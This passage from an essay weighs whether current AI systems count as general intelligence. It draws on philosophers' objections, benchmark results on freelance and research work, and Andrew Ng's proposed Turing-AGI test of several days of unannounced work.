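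In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argued that it isn't biased to demand more of a machine than of a person. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple in a grocery is real, but should look harder after learning that many people are making imitation fruit. Similarly, someone who knows that engineers built a system to produce humanlike text has a reason for doubt that doesn't apply to a neighbour.

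That is a good argument for caution, but Maudlin goes further, citing a look-up table like Block's to argue that no output alone could ever be enough. When another commenter raised the question of performance, Maudlin added that language models show that an unintelligent system needn't be bigger than the visible universe. This assumes the models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny.

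Daniel Story found an inconsistency in their definition. They define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but when critics ask for tasks that need a body, they call the demand anthropocentric. Story replied that the definition was already based on humans. A narrower claim, covering only tasks done through text and images, could avoid the problem.

Chen and colleagues compared language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be wise while speaking only when asked. Will Conner objected that general intelligence plausibly requires forming new goals in new situations, and he wanted much more argument than this comparison. Astra's later results are relevant to his objection because a player of an unexplained game has to work out what to aim for. But Astra's instructions told it to win, so it was finding the game's goal rather than deciding what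 was worth doing.

The sharpest disagreement is over how much efficiency in learning matters. Chen and colleagues say that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a year. They are right about skill at chess, but by Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent. Someone who uses that definition can therefore accept every result that Chen and colleagues cite and still reject their conclusion. Elisa Freschi made a related objection, that infants learn language from far less data than a model needs.

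### Results on real work

Tests of paid work come closer to OpenAI's old definition of AGI. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was judged at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. About a year later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

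Astra solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3's hidden games using its own memory features, but it failed almost four in five freelance projects. Progress on the projects has still been very fast. A score of 41.3% would have seemed very unlikely when the best score was 2.5%.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

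These averages show that the models did much of what Epoch wanted. But an employer can't use four-fifths of a report if the missing fifth is the main finding. Epoch found that the models struggled to pick out the key findings, reused existing ideas, and relied on their first attempts.

Games and puzzles require little of this judgement because players can tell whether they have succeeded. In ARC-AGI-3, the next level begins when a player completes the current one, and someone solving a grid puzzle can test a rule on the examples. Chollet and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that AI could reliably automate a task if the AI's training covered the subject and there was a way to check the answer. A research report has no such check, so the worker has to recognise when the report is good enough. The models Epoch tested preferred their own output to better human work, which would give them little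 reason to revise it.

Buntz describes a similar result from a preprint on AI agents as independent researchers. Given six days and $3,000 each, the agents reviewed the literature, wrote code and ran experiments competently. But they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and had trouble using reviewers' comments, and their papers scored too low to be accepted.

Work also has limits as a test of general intelligence, though. The human standard in both studies is a specialist, and most people would fail most of the tasks. An illustrator given an engineer's project would probably do worse than Claude Fable 5.2, but nobody would conclude that the illustrator lacked general intelligence. Success can also come from experience with many similar projects, which new-task tests are designed to exclude. A fairer comparison would give the models and capable newcomers the same unfamiliar job and the same time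 to learn it.

### Ng's Turing-AGI test

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) proposes a similar test, which he calls the Turing-AGI test. The subject is either an AI system or a skilled professional, working at a computer with internet access, a web browser and video calls. A judge designs several days of work and doesn't reveal it in advance. For example, the subject might train as a call centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The AI system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

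Ng kept Turing's judge because developers tend to tune their models to a fixed set of questions, even if only indirectly, and such a set covers only a small part of intelligence. A judge who can ask for anything is much harder to prepare for. But Ng dropped the goal of deception. In the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the Turing test, machines needed to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges, which has little to do with useful work.

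The format therefore tests several abilities that short puzzles don't, including learning from instruction and responding to criticism over days. It also doesn't penalize a machine for outperforming humans, as Turing's test does, so an inhumanly fast answer can only help.

A poster on the discussion forum for Ng's newsletter, *The Batch*, asked whether any test designed by people could be new enough to avoid known patterns. Probably none could, but a task only has to be different enough that a system that had merely practised other tasks would usually do it badly.

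The time required is a more serious difficulty. One job is weak evidence of generality, for the same reason that one question is weak evidence in Dennett's quick probe. But even five jobs of several days each, all also done by a skilled person for comparison, would take weeks. A tester can run hundreds of puzzles in that time, so testers have to trade the number of tasks against how realistic they are.

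The choice of job matters too. A model could do well at call centre work largely by imitation, because the work follows scripts and generates a huge number of recorded conversations. The judge could make the same job a better test by inventing the company, its products and its refund rules, and then changing one of the rules on the second day.
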